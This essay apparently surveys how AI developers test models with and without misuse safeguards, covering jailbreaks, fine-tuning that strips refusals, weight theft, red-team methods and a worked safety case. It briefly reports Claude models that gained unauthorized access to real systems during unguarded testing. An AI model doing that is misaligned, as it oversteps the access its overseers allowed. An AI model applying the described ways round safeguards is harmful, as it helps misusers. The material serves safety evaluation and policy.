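# Planning for worst-case misuse when AI safeguards may fail

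## Testing an AI model with and without its safeguards

AI developers add safeguards to their models so that people cannot use them to build weapons, break into computer systems or do other serious harm. These safeguards, also called mitigations, include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, banning accounts and limiting who gets access. Most safeguards do not remove the model's underlying ability to help with harmful tasks. A model that can help a vaccine laboratory with virology contains much of the knowledge a weapon-maker would want, even if a safeguard blocks access to it. Planning for worst-case misuse starts from the possibility that the safeguard will fail.

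Planning for worst-case misuse raises three questions. Should a developer test a model with its safeguards off to learn what harm it could help someone do? Should it prepare for safeguard failures that seem unlikely? And what are the drawbacks of that preparation when the developer decides whether to release the model and to whom?

### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls. Users send it requests through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model), while the developer keeps the files that make up the model, known as its weights. This allows the developer to add safeguards at several points. Companies typically use several safeguards together instead of relying on any one, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

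The innermost layer is the training data. Before training, a developer can use keyword lists and automated filters to remove documents on topics such as weapons development. Users can't extract information the model never learned. But the same biology is used to study both vaccines and pathogens, so thorough filtering would make the model useless for a lot of legitimate science. A model can also sometimes piece together a dangerous answer from information that looks harmless, or a user can supply the missing knowledge.

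The next safeguard is training the model to refuse. After the model has learned from text, the developer trains it further on example answers and people's ratings of its replies, so that it declines dangerous requests. This training changes only how the model responds, and the knowledge stays in its weights. The Frontier Model Forum considers whether such training can be made reliable an open question.

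Classifiers are programs separate from the model that check each request or answer in real time and block those they identify as dangerous. They do not depend on the model's own refusals. They sometimes block harmless requests, which are called false positives. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable's cybersecurity classifiers because the model had become better at cyberattacks. The company expects the classifiers to keep blocking some benign work as a result.

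Account monitoring is slower, but it can detect patterns across many conversations. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers outside the live exchange to find successful and attempted jailbreaks. It also has a team that looks for organized misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that this team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, cyber operations and biological misuse. Monitoring can end a campaign, but it cannot retract answers the model has already given.

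Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic limits Mythos to people and organizations it has vetted, an arrangement known as trusted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split for the next version.

The last layer is security that protects the model's weights from hackers, spies and dishonest staff. Most of the other layers depend on it, because classifiers and account bans work only while the model stays on the developer's machines. Those safeguards also have to be running, and from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover its contractors' traffic, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

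### Four ways the layers fail

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the research organization FAR.AI, describes four ways a dangerous ability can reach someone who should not have it.

One way safeguards can fail is through a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The attacker is still using the hosted service, so monitoring still applies and the developer can fix the weakness after finding it. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. One person can find such a jailbreak and many others can reuse it.

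People can also use fine-tuning services to undo a model's refusals. A customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, usually to make it better at a specialized job. Providers screen the uploads, but several research teams have got past the screening. Bowen and colleagues point out that when they wrote, Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the data.

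Theft of the weights is worse, because a hacker or insider who takes them can run the model without the company's classifiers, monitoring or access limits. The effects of data filtering and the trained refusals remain because they are in the weights, but the thief can remove the refusals with further training. If the company keeps a copy without refusals for research, a thief who takes that copy can skip this step.

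The developer of an open-weight model publishes its files, so anyone can download, alter and run them without having to break in, and the developer cannot recall them. Attacks that researchers or criminals develop on an open model may also work on closed, hosted models.

A better classifier therefore lowers the risk from jailbreaks but not from theft of the model. To estimate how bad a failure could be, a developer has to specify which kind of failure it means.

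### Two kinds of test

A pre-mitigation evaluation tests what a model can do when it does not refuse and no filter is running. A post-mitigation evaluation tests what users, including hostile ones, can get from the model with its safeguards on. Suppose testers put the same virology question to a model under both conditions. A useless answer suggests that the model lacks the knowledge if the safeguards are off, but if they are on, it may mean only that refusal training or a classifier blocked a useful answer. The testers would then try to get around that safeguard.

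There is often no stage of training at which a model is finished but has no safeguards, although the term "pre-mitigation" suggests one. A model fresh from its initial training on text is not yet good at following instructions, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) cautions that testing so early may not be informative. Bowen and colleagues explain that the later training that makes the model useful may teach it to refuse at the same time. The developer therefore has to build a separate version for evaluation, called a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request. Some companies use the term "low-refusal" instead, but they don't always report how often the model still refuses.

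According to its September card, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. It used the same snapshot to study uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Refusals would have lowered the scores. The snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, but Anthropic judged this too rare to change its conclusions.

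A helpful-only model, which has had its refusals removed, is different from the version that trusted customers get. Mythos 5.1 as released still refuses many malicious requests. A helpful-only model can still have some safeguards. If certain documents were left out of its training, it still has not seen them after its refusals are removed. Running models in this state also carries a risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

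### Why both tests give a lower bound

Passing a hard test shows that a model can do at least that much, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't draw it out. Getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation, and nobody knows when it is complete. A model with web access and good software around it will do better on the same task than the bare model, and two models with different strengths may do together what neither can do alone. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside users often improve their techniques quickly after a release, so a model may be able to do things months later that it couldn't do at launch. It suggests leaving a margin for these improvements or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

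Post-mitigation tests have the same weakness on the attack side. If a team spends a month on a model and finds no jailbreak, it has shown only that its own attacks failed, and someone else may find one a week later. Anthropic's wording for Fable 5.1 reflects this limit. The company says it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", which does not rule one out.

Let C be the most dangerous help anyone could get from a model with its safeguards removed and the best possible elicitation, and let A be the most an attacker could get from the same model with its safeguards in place. An attacker cannot get more help than the model can give, so A ≤ C. Testing yields measured values c and a, where c ≤ C and a ≤ A. If the unguarded model cannot do something, no jailbreak will make the guarded one do it, so a developer would like to use c as a ceiling on A. This works only if c is close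 to C. If the testers gave up early, c may be lower than A, and a patient attacker could get more out of the guarded model than the testers got out of the unguarded one.

The bound is also on performance at the tested task, which may be a poor proxy for the harm. One of Anthropic's biology evaluations checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic plans to retire it, partly because the automatic grader can pass designs that would not work biologically. A high score on it could overstate the danger even while the testing as a whole understates what the model can do.

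### Capability thresholds

To decide how to act on test results, most large developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer first tests whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the risk that remains, called residual risk, is acceptable.

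In the first stage, a developer can build on earlier work by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. It can also test whether the model helps with a specific bottleneck, such as the laboratory skill that experts think keeps novices from making a weapon. Or it can simulate a long stretch of an attack, give the model to some participants but not others, and compare how well the two groups do.

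Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

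Anthropic does not claim to be certain that Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-1 threshold. It treats the model as crossing it mainly because it had already treated weaker models that way, and the test results were consistent with this. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with an expert average of 0.221. It did much worse on the DNA-design evaluation, meeting every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic's safeguards for CB-1 models are real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, threat intelligence, rapid response and protection against weight theft. With these in place, Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk as low but not negligible.

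The CB-2 decision took more judgment. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found few original ideas, and they found errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

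In another exercise, however, five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with a plant-disease specialist from those without one, and seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model. This result is uncomfortably close to the CB-2 definition, although five teams are few and a plant pathologist is not necessarily a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, but kept the extra restrictions on dual-use biology research that it had put on the previous model.

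The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated CB-2 threshold among the company's policy changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, thinks the new wording is narrower. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he objects that it covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model might help create a new weapon. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have changed it.

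## The case for testing every model without its safeguards

In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues argued that AI companies should test their most capable models both with and without safeguards, and report both results. At the time, most companies that published results reported only one of the two. They addressed the argument mainly to policymakers, who would otherwise have to judge a release on whichever result the company chose to publish.

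Testing a model with its safeguards on doesn't show how bad a jailbreak or a theft of the weights would be. Bowen and colleagues would run the test without safeguards even where a bypass seems extremely unlikely, though that test doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to get unrestricted access to the model.

The difference between a model's measured scores with safeguards off (c) and on (a) estimates how much danger only the safeguards hold back. If a model scores 80 without safeguards and 10 with them, almost all of its safety depends on those safeguards, and the developer has good reason to spend heavily on them and on protecting the weights. If another model scores 12 and 10, there is little to protect. Testing only with safeguards on would give a score of 10 in both cases. The estimate c − a is rough because both scores are lower bounds, so their difference can be too high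 or too low.

### Four combinations of ability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues sort models by whether they have dangerous abilities with their safeguards off and whether they reliably refuse dangerous requests with their safeguards on.

If a model has no dangerous abilities and refuses reliably, it is probably safe both as a hosted service and as an open-weight release, because an attacker who got past the refusals would gain little.

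If a model has no dangerous abilities but often complies with dangerous requests, the company can probably still release it, since its answers would be of little use to an attacker. But the next model may know more and refuse just as rarely, so the company should fix its safeguards before releasing that one.

For a model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses harmful requests, the method of release matters most. The company may be able to host the model safely with suitable restrictions, but it should not publish the weights, because users could then remove the refusals. It also needs highly reliable safeguards before letting customers fine-tune the model, and should invest in security against theft.

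If a model has dangerous abilities and complies with dangerous requests, the company should not release it in any form until it has better safeguards.

Release decisions under this scheme do not always require both results. For an open-weight release, only the ability test matters. For a hosted release, one good result of either kind is enough to rule out the worst combination. Bowen and colleagues disagree with people who conclude that a developer can stop testing there. They want both results because these also show a company where to put its effort. A company that has never tested its model without safeguards doesn't know how much a theft of the weights would matter. A company that skips the refusal tests because its current model is harmless may not discover that its safeguards are weak until it has a dangerous model to protect.

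The scheme also treats dangerous ability and reliable refusal as yes-or-no properties, though both vary by degree. Somebody has to decide how much ability counts as dangerous and how much refusal counts as reliable, and the paper's demonstration shows how much depends on that choice.

### A demonstration on four models from 2024

The researchers wanted to place four models in this scheme: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Companies keep the versions without safeguards private, so the researchers needed a substitute.

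The researchers estimated the four models' ability with WMDP-Chem, a public set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions cover knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but they are harmless enough that models with safeguards will answer them. The models almost never refused, so the researchers could treat each model's score as a minimum for what it would score without safeguards.

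To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone planning a chemical attack might ask. They kept only the 39 rewritten requests that Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, labeled unsafe. They then used an automated grader called StrongREJECT to judge whether each model had complied.

| Model | Chemistry score | Compliance with dangerous requests | Verdict if 60% is too high | Verdict if up to 80% is acceptable |
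|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% | Needs stronger safeguards before any release | Suitable for release, but safeguards need work before the next model |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Possibly safe to host, with the weights well protected | Suitable for release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even as an open-weight model | Suitable for release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even as an open-weight model | Suitable for release |

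In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a shorter July version of the argument, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance and called them arbitrary. Neither number comes from a formal risk assessment, so a score of 60% has no known relation to anyone's chance of making a chemical weapon. Raising the 60% threshold to 80% moves GPT-4o from unfit for any release to suitable for release, without any change to the model.

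GPT-4o's compliance rate stands out wherever the threshold is set. A company that tested only for dangerous knowledge, and considered 75% acceptable, would not have noticed that the model's refusals were weak. The demonstration was meant to show this, and it does.

With 39 requests, each one changes a model's compliance rate by about 2.6 percentage points. Sampling error alone gives GPT-4o a 95% range of about 34% to 66%, while the other three models fall somewhere between 5% and 30%. GPT-4o probably did comply more often than the rest, but 39 requests are too few to rank the others. The chemistry scores are more precise, at plus or minus about five points, but the top of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range is still right at the 60% line.

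The multiple-choice questions are a bigger problem than the sample size. Picking the right answer is much easier than guiding someone through making a chemical agent, and the researchers chose these questions partly because they were mild enough for a model with safeguards to answer. A model's score is a lower bound only on how it would do on the same questions without safeguards.

The researchers also made their requests without trying to jailbreak the models. A determined attacker would try harder, so the refusal test did not establish that o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro refuses reliably. Bowen and colleagues recommend separate tests of how well safeguards resist jailbreaks and abuse of fine-tuning services, and of what people could do with direct access to the weights.

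The researchers could make a more direct comparison with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family. With little effort, they retrained five models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), to stop refusing requests. The original models refused between 69% and 99% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while the retrained ones refused at most 6%. Scores on the multiple-choice chemistry questions moved by no more than two points. The refusals had left the models' knowledge intact, which also supports using a guarded model's multiple-choice score in place of the unguarded model's.

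The open-ended results from the same experiment fit less well. The retrained models also refused far fewer of the 39 open-ended requests, but most of them did not give more correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 80% to 8%, while its accuracy slipped from 18% to 15%. Only Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate, rising from 15% to 23%. Bowen and colleagues point out that the automated grader makes mistakes, and they trust the multiple-choice scores more. They may be right, but the models may not have known enough to answer open questions well. In that case, the multiple-choice scores overstated how useful the models would be to an attacker.

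### What companies test and publish

For their 2025 paper, Bowen and colleagues also surveyed what the leading companies had disclosed. Only OpenAI, in its report on o1, had published a detailed comparison of results with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused and reported whether they crossed its capability thresholds, but not how well the safeguards worked. Google had reported that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models, but gave no refusal rate and no results without safeguards.

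The other developers disclosed less. Meta wrote one sentence about weapons risk for Llama 3.1, reporting no meaningful uplift, and did not make clear which version of the model it meant. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused requests. Alibaba reported a few compliance rates for Qwen-2 on topics such as fraud and pornography, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for V3. Outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Safety Institute, mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

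Anthropic now publishes both kinds of result. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of the model and on a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score. This is a sensible way to estimate what the model can do at most, but it doesn't show how much refusals lowered the other scores, so readers can't tell how much of the model's safety depends on refusals.

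The same system card describes less testing for other risks. Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials for Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not go beyond the already tested Mythos 5. It also did no dedicated red teaming for chemical weapons, for which it has monitoring and blocking classifiers.

Anthropic turned off its safeguards for most of its tests of cybersecurity ability. In one test, Opus 5 had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. It succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for the older Opus 4.8 and 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic separately reported the share of harmful cyber requests that its classifiers caught, which was nearly the same as for Fable 5. Because the first result counts working attacks and the second counts flagged requests, together they don't show how many of the 131 attacks a user of the released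 model could have produced.

Anthropic's test of online influence campaigns is the closest it comes to a matched comparison. The helpful-only version of Opus 5 fell well short of running such a campaign by itself, and the finished model refused the tasks. Under Bowen and colleagues' scheme, Opus 5 counts as a model with strong refusals and no dangerous ability in this area.

In September, Anthropic also used the helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for automated tests on known biological weapons, but it used the final model for automated tests on new ones. The tests on new weapons involve technical work such as designing RNA sequences, which a model is presumably less likely to refuse.

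OpenAI tests the layers of its safeguards separately. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it ran jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public service, so the results show how well the trained refusals hold up alone. The company says that jailbreaking the real service would be much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards in separate sections.

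The fullest recent example of what Bowen and colleagues asked for comes from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model. One had no biological safeguards, another had its classifiers disabled but kept its trained refusals, and others had the full safeguards that the public would get.

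An early version of the variant with disabled classifiers rarely refused test requests for help with evading biological screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused when tested the same way. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

A simple comparison with and without safeguards would have missed this problem, because the fully protected model refused when its classifiers were working and the unprotected one was meant to comply. The testers found the missing refusals only when they removed one layer and left the other in place. Ordinary users could not have exploited the gap on this test at the time, but anyone who got past the classifiers would have faced almost no further refusals. When a model has several layers of safeguards, it is therefore worth switching them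 off one at a time as well as all together.

This also makes it important to specify which safeguards are off, which companies still don't do consistently. Anthropic's September system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", yet the company needed the helpful-only snapshot to get around the model's refusals. Anthropic also writes in one place that it ran all its tests for catastrophic risks on the final version of Mythos 5.1, which is inconsistent with its use of that snapshot. When OpenAI tests a model without "system-level safeguards", the trained refusals remain.

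Bowen and colleagues had complained about vague terms like these in 2025. They proposed that a model should be called "pre-mitigation" only if it complies with every request it is able to help with. Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot doesn't quite meet this standard because it occasionally refuses.

The best overview of the other large developers is from late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had published much more by then than at the time of the earlier survey. It reported tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological knowledge, and cyber tests in which the model crossed an early-warning threshold. xAI reported biology, chemistry and cyber scores for Grok-4. The institute mentioned helpful-only versions for Anthropic alone, but the other companies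 may have had them too.

Meta said that it had evaluated whether Llama 4 could help people carry out attacks with such weapons, but gave no details of its methods. The institute found no biological, chemical or cyber tests for DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max or GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 are open-weight models, so testing them without safeguards comes closest to measuring what an attacker will have. In late 2025, their developers were among those that disclosed the least about such tests.

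### Government access and secrecy

Bowen and colleagues want the law to require companies to give government agencies that work on AI safety access to their models, including the versions without safeguards. They do not think companies' own reports are enough, because without this access nobody outside a company can check its claim that a model has no dangerous abilities. The access would come with strict security rules and confidentiality agreements, because a model without safeguards is dangerous to share.

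A detailed public report on what a model can do without its safeguards could help attackers by showing them which model is worth stealing or which parts of a weapons project it helps with most. Bowen and colleagues accept that companies may have to keep some results and methods secret. They propose that companies at least tell the public whether a model crossed each capability threshold. Companies would give the full methods and results in confidence to a trusted government body, such as an AI safety institute, which would write a summary for the public.

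Reporting only whether a model crosses a threshold protects the details, but readers learn very little, because a model just below the threshold gets the same report as one far below it. In their July version, Bowen and colleagues suggested that companies consider publishing the actual scores, as OpenAI had done for o1.

Some companies now routinely publish their results. Anthropic published Opus 5's scores on its virology tests to two or three decimal places. Mowshowitz quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also publishes a redacted version of its overall risk report, with a section on what it redacts. Secrecy may still justify withholding the details of a method, but these examples make it a weak excuse for publishing no results.

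Outside testers have better access than they had in early 2025. Anthropic lets external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. It also gave the UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, an early snapshot of Opus 5. The snapshot completed a simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic does not specify whether its safeguards were on. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to test the abilities of its Astra model with government agencies and selected safety organizations, and to recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier evaluations.

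Even testers who are given access have little time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. That was enough time for SecureBio to find the missing refusals and for OpenAI to fix them, but not for a slower test, such as a laboratory study with human participants.

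Much of this access still depends on the company, which can choose its testers and decide what to give them. Bowen and colleagues asked for a legal requirement because without one, an agency can examine a model only if the developer agrees.

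## The case for judging a model as it will be deployed

Almost nobody outside an AI company uses a helpful-only model. The public gets a version trained to refuse, with classifiers and account monitoring around it, and the harm people do with the model depends on what that version gives them. On this view, a developer deciding whether to release a hosted model should judge it by its residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards on, because a test with them off evaluates a product the developer doesn't intend to offer.

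Two models with similar knowledge can carry very different risks. When FAR.AI priced attacks on four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Ranking the four by unguarded ability would not have shown this difference. If release decisions depended on unguarded ability, a developer with excellent safeguards would be judged the same as one with none, and a model that could help a vaccine laboratory might never be released because of harmful answers that its safeguards would stop anyone from getting.

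Bowen and colleagues set out a more systematic version of this view before arguing against it. This version starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use (a definition they take from a 1997 British defence standard). If the purpose of testing is to support a safety case, a developer can stop testing once it has one sound case.

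Policymakers have taken different approaches to this question. Bowen and colleagues read California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, as requiring developers to make a reasonable safety case but not explicitly requiring results both with and without safeguards. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers called for a comparison of a model's risk with and without them.

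### Inability and safeguards

A developer can argue from inability, claiming that a model is safe because it lacks the dangerous ability. The evidence comes from testing the model with its safeguards off. If the argument is sound, it holds however the safeguards fail. Its weak point is that testers may fail to draw out an ability the model has.

A developer can also argue that the model has the ability but safeguards keep users from getting at it. The evidence for this comes from people trying to break the safeguards. The argument holds only while the safeguards are running and nobody has found a way past them, and it does not cover theft of the weights.

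A developer who thinks one safety case suffices may still have to test the model without safeguards, because arguing that the model is incapable of serious harm requires that test. The disagreement with Bowen and colleagues is sharpest when a developer relies on safeguards and considers testing without them unnecessary. This becomes more common as models improve, because developers can no longer argue that their models are incapable. Anthropic has already stopped making that argument for known biological and chemical weapons.

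### A worked safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete safety argument based on safeguards for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The group included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They assume that the model without safeguards would give meaningful help with some large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the model is unable to help.

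The case's top-level claim is that the model, with its safeguards on, does not raise expected harm above a threshold T. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and the developer can measure it in deaths per year or in money. The case assumes a novice attacker who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The hypothetical safeguards are refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks, and a daily update that trains the model and classifiers against newly found attacks.

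The developer first has experts on the threat write a representative set of the harmful requests such an attacker would need to make. This is difficult when there are many ways to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work, reasoning that if users can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

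A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members can reword a request, split it up or start with the requests that look easiest, and they can use anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. The result for each member is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

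The case depends on the testers being better than attackers at breaking safeguards. The developer therefore hires people with a record of doing so, pays them bonuses for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. Letting the testers choose the order of their requests also makes the test stricter, because a real attacker would have to get each answer when their project needed it.

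Banning testers would interrupt the testing, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a tester gets five answers in 40 hours and would have been banned twice, and replacing each account takes ten hours, the developer records 60 hours.

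In the test, the developer also updates the defenses every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. With daily updates alone, a tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the next update. An attacker working on a long project might need only a few answers a day, so the jailbreak could stop working before it helped much.

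An attacker might continue after the testers stop, so the developer combines the testers' curves and extends them to estimate how long it would take to get a given number of requests answered. The estimate includes a range to reflect the differences between testers. Clymer and colleagues find this extrapolation so hard that they would rather continue testing throughout the model's release, perhaps through a standing bounty program.

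### From effort to expected harm

A red-team result of, say, 200 hours does not mean much until somebody works out whether 200 hours would put an attacker off. Clymer and colleagues do this with what they call an uplift model. The expected harm per year in a given situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting a time t succeeds. The developer calculates R once for a world where it does not release the model and once for a world where it releases the model with safeguards. The difference is the risk that the release adds. (The printed formula for the first of these uses the success curve for the unguarded model, which looks like a slip, since the paper defines a separate curve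 for attackers with no access to the model.)

The red team's results come in through this equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, Q is the number they would make per unit of time if nothing stopped them, and E(r) is the time they spend evading safeguards to get those r answers. An attacker facing safeguards therefore takes E(r) longer to reach the same chance of success as one with the unguarded model, and some attackers will have given up by then.

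As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year start an attempt, and each success would kill 1,000 people. An attacker needs answers to 50 requests and can use five a week, so the work takes ten weeks with the unguarded model and ends in a 1% chance of success. Without the model, the same work takes 40 weeks. Of the 100 people, 40 would keep going for ten weeks, 10 for 20 weeks, 4 for 30 weeks and 2 for 40 weeks.

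| Situation | Weeks needed | People who last that long | Expected deaths per year | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model not released | 40 | 2 | 20 | – |
| Released without safeguards | 10 | 40 | 400 | 380 |
| Released, evasion takes 10 weeks | 20 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| Released, evasion takes 20 weeks | 30 | 4 | 40 | 20 |

Doubling the time needed to evade the safeguards cuts the added deaths from 80 to 20 a year. If the developer's threshold were 50, the model would fail with the weaker safeguards and pass with the stronger ones. The drop is this large because few attackers in the example are persistent. Of the ten people who last 20 weeks, six give up before week 30. If nine of those ten were willing to continue, the expected deaths with safeguards would fall only from 100 to 90. The benefit of stronger safeguards therefore depends heavily on attackers' patience, which red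 teams cannot measure.

The model also simplifies by treating attempts as independent and assuming that the AI affects the outcome only by changing how long the work takes. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, although an AI known to be easy to jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that tend to overstate the risk. They also call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that it will produce false alarms if the developer is too pessimistic at every step.

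### Watching the model after release

Many more people look for jailbreaks once the public has access, so the hypothetical developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps the red team working for as long as the model is available. If the team's results imply that the risk will cross the threshold, the developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

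Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that appears partway through a release, with no fix available. In the invented example above, the added risk would climb gradually from 20 deaths a year towards 380, because attackers would still have weeks of work to do. In the paper's simulation, which used its own illustrative inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that reacted within one month would have had time to withdraw the model.

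Clymer and colleagues describe the month as a placeholder. A month would be far too long if a jailbreak let somebody cause a disaster within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Their method also fits poorly where an attacker needs only a few answers. It works best for projects that take months and require a lot of help, which is how many people picture a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

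### What the argument takes from the unguarded model

Even this argument about the deployed model relies on tests of the model without its safeguards. The developer uses tests of dangerous abilities to estimate the curve p_pre, which gives the chance of success with an unguarded model. The red team's work shows only how far to shift that curve to the right.

Suppose the testers in the invented example had failed to elicit the model's full capabilities, and ten weeks with the unguarded version really gave an attacker a 3% chance of success instead of 1%. The red team's findings would be the same, but the release with the stronger safeguards would add 100 deaths a year, twice the threshold of 50, instead of 20. Whether 20 weeks of evasion supports a release therefore depends on how much the model's answers would help an attacker.

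The safety case relies on the unguarded model in other ways too. The graders need its answers to know what full help looks like. The simulation assumes that the model behaves like the unguarded version once a universal jailbreak appears. The safety case covers only novices on one route to harm, so the developer must also show that the model could not raise the risk above the threshold in any other way. Clymer and colleagues base that claim on experts' interpretation of the dangerous-capability tests, so their argument from safeguards includes an argument from inability.

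Clymer and colleagues allow that the full calculation may be unnecessary when safeguards are strong enough that evading them clearly takes longer than the time an attacker would save. But someone still has to estimate the time saved, or else assume the worst about the model, for example that anyone who gets all 50 answers will succeed. If each success caused 1,000 deaths and the threshold were 50 deaths a year on top of the existing 20, the developer making that assumption would have to prove that only about one attacker every 14 years would outlast the safeguards, which is much harder than testing the unguarded model.

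I therefore think the strongest version of the deployed-model view requires a pre-mitigation test, but gives the developer no reason to base the release decision on that result alone. Bowen and colleagues go further and ask for both pre- and post-mitigation tests, even when one would be enough to decide whether to release the model.

### The dispute over "inherent risk"

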